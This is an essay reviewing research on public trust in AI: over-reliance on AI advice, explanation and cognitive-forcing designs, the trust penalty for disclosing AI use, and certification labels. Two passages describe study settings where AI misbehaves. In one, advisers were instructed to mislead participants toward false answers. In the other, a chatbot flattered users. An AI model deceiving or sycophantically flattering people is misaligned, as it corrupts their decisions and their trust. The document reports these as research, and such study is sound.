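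But arguments also helped people sometimes. On the earlier questions, when people got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, its arguments for true answers persuaded them 81% of the time and its arguments for false ones 48%. Messages without arguments were no more persuasive for true answers than for false ones. Across all four experiments, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, and almost none among people who were 50% confident. These analyses were unplanned, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. They fit the idea that people need some knowledge of their own before an argument can help them judge an answer, but people mostly ask AI about things they don't know.

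The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback throughout. In the first conversation, before either had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last question, GPT-5's success rate had risen only to 90% when its record was perfect, and had fallen to 55% when it had been right half the time. People seem to start with a lot of trust in AI advice and lose some of it when they see the advice fail. Researchers who expect transparency to build trust may be wrong to assume that people start with little.

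Jones and colleagues told their advisers to mislead people, which ordinary assistants have no instructions to do. They also did not pay participants for correct answers, and people might be more careful with their own money or health. But the experiments gave unusually clear feedback straight after each decision. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot may wait years to see how things turn out, and even then may not know whether the advice was responsible.

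### Designs that help people catch mistakes

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into ones that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and ones that help them understand the system. The first approach had better results in Raees and Papangelis's review. Second opinions and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, both improved appropriate reliance. Explanations that listed the important factors or showed similar cases had no effect.

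In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several kinds of cognitive forcing, such as making people decide before they saw the AI's advice or wait for it to appear. These reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to leave out the features that would protect them. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others from cognitive forcing. Jones and colleagues found that such people were also harder to mislead, but that people who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not.

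Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes, where an AI system recommended an exit and explained its answer by drawing the route. In hard mazes, checking whether the line crossed a wall was much less work than solving the maze, and the explanations reduced over-reliance on the system. In easy mazes they made no difference. In an example from the Atlas, twelve experts assessed a system's suggestions of new medical uses for existing drugs. Explanations made their assessments more accurate. The experts also took longer, because they used the explanations to bring in their own knowledge.

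A recruiter using job-ranking software can check an explanation such as "no recognised accounting qualification" against the CV and see that the applicant qualified abroad. "Low overall fit with the role" gives her nothing to check. A framework based only on whether the system provides an explanation would treat the two alike.

Studies that showed people how confident a system was have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's accuracy, while written explanations did not. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and others that may help reconcile these findings. In that study, confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because people could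 not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores. If the ranking software is 70% confident about each of 100 applicants, and that figure is accurate, a recruiter knows it is wrong about roughly 30 of them but not which ones. Scores are more useful when they vary, because she can spend her time on the applicants with low scores.

Persuasive explanations can lead people to accept bad advice from AI, and warnings may lead them to reject good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI help. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected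 more good advice. Some participants also became more confident after relying on the AI badly. The same paper describes an earlier study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources, which gives people something to check, was associated with less over-reliance.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laypeople. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work. Experienced recruiters might notice more mistakes, but they would also see hundreds of scores a week and have less time for each.

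The recruiters would also lack the feedback that made such a difference to Jones and colleagues' participants, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The retail chain could supply some feedback by mixing in old applications that several experienced recruiters had already assessed carefully, and telling recruiters immediately when they had been wrong to follow the software.

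## Whether AI disclosures and trust labels change trust

The public usually gets much less to read and question than the explanations in those experiments, such as a sentence disclosing that someone used AI, or a seal certifying that a system has passed an audit. EU law now requires some of these disclosures, while seals are mostly voluntary. In experiments, people often trust someone less when she discloses that she used AI, and often trust a system more when it has a seal. Neither result by itself shows that their trust has become better calibrated.

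### The penalty for admitting AI use

The largest set of experiments on disclosure appears in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. Across 13 experiments, more than 5,000 participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, designers and investment funds, among others. In all 13, participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not.

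In an experiment that the academic Glessmer (2025) describes on her blog, students trusted a professor less if he said he had used AI to grade a test than if he said a teaching assistant had graded it, or said nothing, so they were not just objecting to him delegating his work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a university press release (Ober, 2025), puts the fall in trust at 16%, which would be a drop from 5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, for example. In two other experiments, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

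Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of softening the admission of AI use. Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but frequent AI users were no more forgiving than others. The two researchers call this a form of hypocrisy in *I Use AI at Work*, an article for EGADE Business School.

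Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the use of AI, for example by running a text through a detector. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), also by the two researchers, therefore concludes that disclosing it may be the better policy. But this depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a consultant's clients would trust her 16 points less if she disclosed her use of AI and 30 points less if someone else exposed it. On average, she would lose less trust by disclosing only if the chance of exposure were above 16/30, or 53%.

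In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

### Why people object

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of *legitimacy*, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for their role. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up in *Social Psychology Quarterly*, they asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns. When the researchers asked about different aspects of legitimacy, people complained that using ChatGPT wasn't normal practice, that she was neglecting her job, and that it was insincere. One wrote that she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". (The researchers disclosed that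 they had used ChatGPT to score the answers.)

Respondents were asked whether her *disclosure* was appropriate, but the quoted answers are about her use of AI. The respondents apparently objected to that use rather than to her honesty about it.

In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.82. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, there is about a 63% chance that a random person who didn't see the disclosure would trust him more than a random person who did.

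People who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice that the practice is unusual, which makes them question his commitment and sincerity. A replication found the same pattern. But the researchers measured these perceptions without changing them one at a time, so they can't establish the order.

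A dismissal letter is also a rather extreme case, because employees expect their boss to give it some personal attention. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) supports this reading. It analysed 990 evaluations and found the steepest losses in social and interpersonal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

An AI label may lower readers' opinion of a text's creator without lowering their trust in the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Irene Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally with and without an AI label, but thought its creator was less qualified and had made less effort when it was labelled.

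### How much detail news readers want

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI disclosures reduce readers' trust in a news article or in the outlet that published it. They recruited 40 people, mostly from around a research campus, and excluded six who had not noticed or read a disclosure. The other 34 read short articles on politics and lifestyle that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written.

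Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. In two more sessions, 16 people saw one-line disclosures and 18 saw detailed ones. The detailed disclosures included a list of what the AI had done, a statement that a human had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Readers could spend a token to see an article's source, and at the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe.

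| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 41% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed disclosure significantly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles, and average trust in the outlet hardly changed. Subscriptions fell most when the detailed disclosure said that AI had written most of the text, with four of 18 readers subscribing. These numbers are small, and because the session without disclosures always came first, boredom or familiarity with the task could have caused some of the change.

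Even so, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed version and 11 preferred the one-line version. Many suggested a short notice that readers could click for more detail, which would suit both groups.

In an experiment with 1,171 people, Li and Lu (2026) found in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* that AI-generated images lowered trust in news organisations compared with real photographs, regardless of how the outlet disclosed them. Readers were more forgiving if the outlet said it wanted to protect victims' privacy than if it said it wanted to save money. They seem to have cared about the outlet's motives as well as its methods, as Baier's account of trust would predict.

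Readers' trust may depend more on whether they believe a picture is AI-generated than on its label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed they had seen an AI image rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, whether or not they were right, and labels did little to correct their mistakes. However, the study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

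### When nobody mentions the AI

These results leave open whether people dislike AI-assisted work or only the knowledge that AI was involved. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, separated the two by leaving out the disclosure. They had two AI models revise six real posts from before 2020, using four instructions. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three revised posts, without knowing that AI had revised any of them.

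Trust in the AI-revised posts was 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125), so any average effect of the AI was very small. Participants then guessed which posts AI had altered. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38%, and undecided about the rest. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones, because they tended to assume that a person had written everything.

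One instruction told the model to add an idea that was not in the original. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and more transparent than posts the model had only refined, although nobody had checked the new idea and readers could not tell where it came from. Researchers who ask people how transparent something seems may therefore not be measuring how transparent it is.

Readers can't reliably identify AI-written health advice either. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, found that neither training nor personal experience of an illness helped people tell it from human advice. Participants wanted AI authorship disclosed, but they would mostly have to rely on the person posting the advice to disclose it, and that person has reason to fear a penalty for doing so.

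### Labels on posts and chatbots

The Debrief, a news site, describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of science posts with and without a notice that AI had generated them. The notice made accurate posts seem less credible, and people often rated false posts as more credible with it. The notice therefore made readers' trust a worse guide to which posts were accurate.

AI labels can also fail to make a message less persuasive, even when people believe the label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. If the arguments were sound, people were right to react this way, because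 an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it.

For chatbots, the wording of the label makes some difference to trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A label identifying it only as AI had no significant effect on how they saw it. Warnings that it was sycophantic, or about how this could affect them, slightly lowered their trust in the system, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings had little effect on how much its advice influenced people, and they felt just as understood and cared for.

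### Certification labels

Most of the labels so far tell people that AI was involved, whereas a certification label means that someone has examined the system and approved it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, provided early evidence of how people react to certification. They interviewed 12 people without AI expertise and surveyed 302 Swiss adults. They used an existing Swiss seal for digital services, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction.

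Each person in the survey chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, learned about the seal, and rated the same systems again as if each had received the seal. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Everyone learned about the seal between the two ratings, so there was no control group, and participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

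de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who would see a label. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job through a fictional system called MyJob. A label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In their third, with 846 people from a representative British sample, the rise was 0.77 points, and it was about the same for high and low stakes.

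That third experiment also found that people trusted an unlabelled system less if they had rated a labelled one too than if neither system had a label. This lower trust makes sense if the developers without labels are the careless ones, but a careful small company that can't afford an audit would lose trust as well.

Other studies have found no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels did not change trust. It also cites research in which seals on online shops did raise trust. The positive results for AI may therefore depend on the particular label, how researchers explain it, and whether people trust its issuer.

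### What the label certifies

If people responded to what a label certifies, a label with more relevant content should have a larger effect. The second experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes* partly tested this by assigning 232 people to see no label, a plain label, or one that also listed the European expert group's seven requirements. Compared with no label, the plain label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the longer one by 2.63, so the plain label had about 78% of the longer one's effect. The test was only partial because the longer label named the requirements without saying how well the system had met them.

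The participants' extra trust may have been reasonable, since the researchers explained the label to them and an examination by experts deserves some weight. But the systems were fictional, so nobody could tell whether the trust was deserved. Neither *Beyond Black Boxes* nor the Swiss study used a graded label, so neither can show whether people would trust a system with a C less than one with an A. Erlei and colleagues' experimental market, where badges helped people choose better systems, is more informative.

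People may also misunderstand what a label covers. Eleven of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed understood "security" roughly as the label's designers did, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. Some also noticed that the seal didn't cover accuracy. A medical AI can encrypt patients' data and still misdiagnose them, and these interviewees worried that the seal could encourage "blind trust".

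People can think they recognise a trust label that does not exist. The British Assessment Bureau's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem* found that 31.9% of 1,560 British adults surveyed thought they recognised at least one of three invented trust marks. The survey was not about AI, and the bureau sells certification, so it has an interest in persuading people that unverified marks are a problem. Still, a dishonest company could exploit this false recognition by designing its own seal.

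Mistakes by honest issuers matter too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, found that people's trust in the labels was fragile if they were sometimes wrong. This reaction is healthy, but it requires people to find out about the mistakes, which is much easier when the label is on their own holiday photograph than when it certifies a hiring system.

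### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that the public wants more of almost everything frameworks recommend. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about four in five people said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as human oversight, monitoring and independent assurance. Zysk et al. cite a 2024 Salesforce survey in which 42% said transparency would increase their trust, 35% chose human checks on the output, and 32% chose more user control.

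The experiments only partly agree with what people say they want. Two-thirds of the news readers preferred the detailed disclosure, but that version led to the fewest subscriptions. Many people in the Salesforce survey wanted human checks, but in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, saying that a human had reviewed the output did not eliminate the loss of trust. People also said they wanted certification labels, and these did raise trust ratings. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions, although average trust rose by less than ten points out of 100.

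Some of the disagreement arises because the surveys measured trust in AI *systems*, while Schilke and Reimann mostly measured trust in *people* who use them. Survey respondents may also assume that transparency will reveal something they like. A reader who dislikes learning that a journalist let AI write most of an article can value the honesty and still cancel her subscription. People may want disclosure so that they can decide whom not to trust.

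Most of these experiments also don't show what people do when something is at stake. Some participants rated a fictional hiring system but did not send it a CV. *Beyond Black Boxes* measured whether people intended to use the systems, not whether they used them, and the news readers did not pay for their subscriptions. The samples are also narrow. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), the main disclosure experiments it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, all used American, Dutch or British samples. It also reports that disclosure in advertising sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it.

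### Failure or correction

Transparency may be working even when an honest disclosure lowers trust, because people who don't know about the AI may be trusting someone on the basis of a false belief. The warehouse workers who saw no disclosure probably assumed that the director had written the dismissal letter himself. If they trusted him partly because he seemed to have taken some care over it, but he had barely read ChatGPT's draft, a disclosure would have corrected their mistake.

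Whether people are right to trust someone less for using AI depends on what they are trusting that person to do. Schilke and Reimann also tested analytical tasks such as estimating tax refunds. A client mainly wants the right figure, so if an accountant who uses AI is as accurate as one who doesn't, he is wrong to trust her less. A client who cares about keeping his tax records confidential might still have a good reason to object, but he would need to know which AI system she used and what it stored.

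Two of Schilke and Reimann's findings are hard to explain as correction alone. Disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew that AI was involved, so it can't have done so only by informing them. People also trusted an AI system working on its own more than a person who used AI for the same task. Doubts about the person's effort might explain that difference, but doubts about the technology's accuracy would not.

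Voluntary disclosure also distorts comparisons between people. Suppose two equally good consultants both use AI, and their clients start with 100 points of trust in each. The one who discloses it drops to 84, while the one who hides it stays at 100. Each client may be reacting sensibly to what he knows, but the more honest consultant ends up with less trust. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend that any compulsory disclosure come with strict enforcement. They suggest using AI detectors for this, but detectors could make things worse if they wrongly flagged work that people had written themselves.

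To find out whether disclosure improves calibration, researchers need to vary the quality of the work as well as the label. The experiment with science posts did this, and the label did harm. The news study is more encouraging, because readers checked more sources when they knew about the AI. Curiosity about the topic was their most common reason, but 19 of the 34 also mentioned trust. Readers who check an article can find out whether it deserves their trust, which is more useful than thinking less of all work that involves AI.

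The trust penalty for disclosing AI use may fade as AI becomes a normal part of work, since much of the objection is that using it is unusual. Disclosure would then harm honest people less, but it would also tell readers less, because they would assume that nearly everyone used AI. A statement of what the author had checked would tell them more. For example, if a recruiter says she read every application the software ranked low, an auditor could check that claim against the logs.
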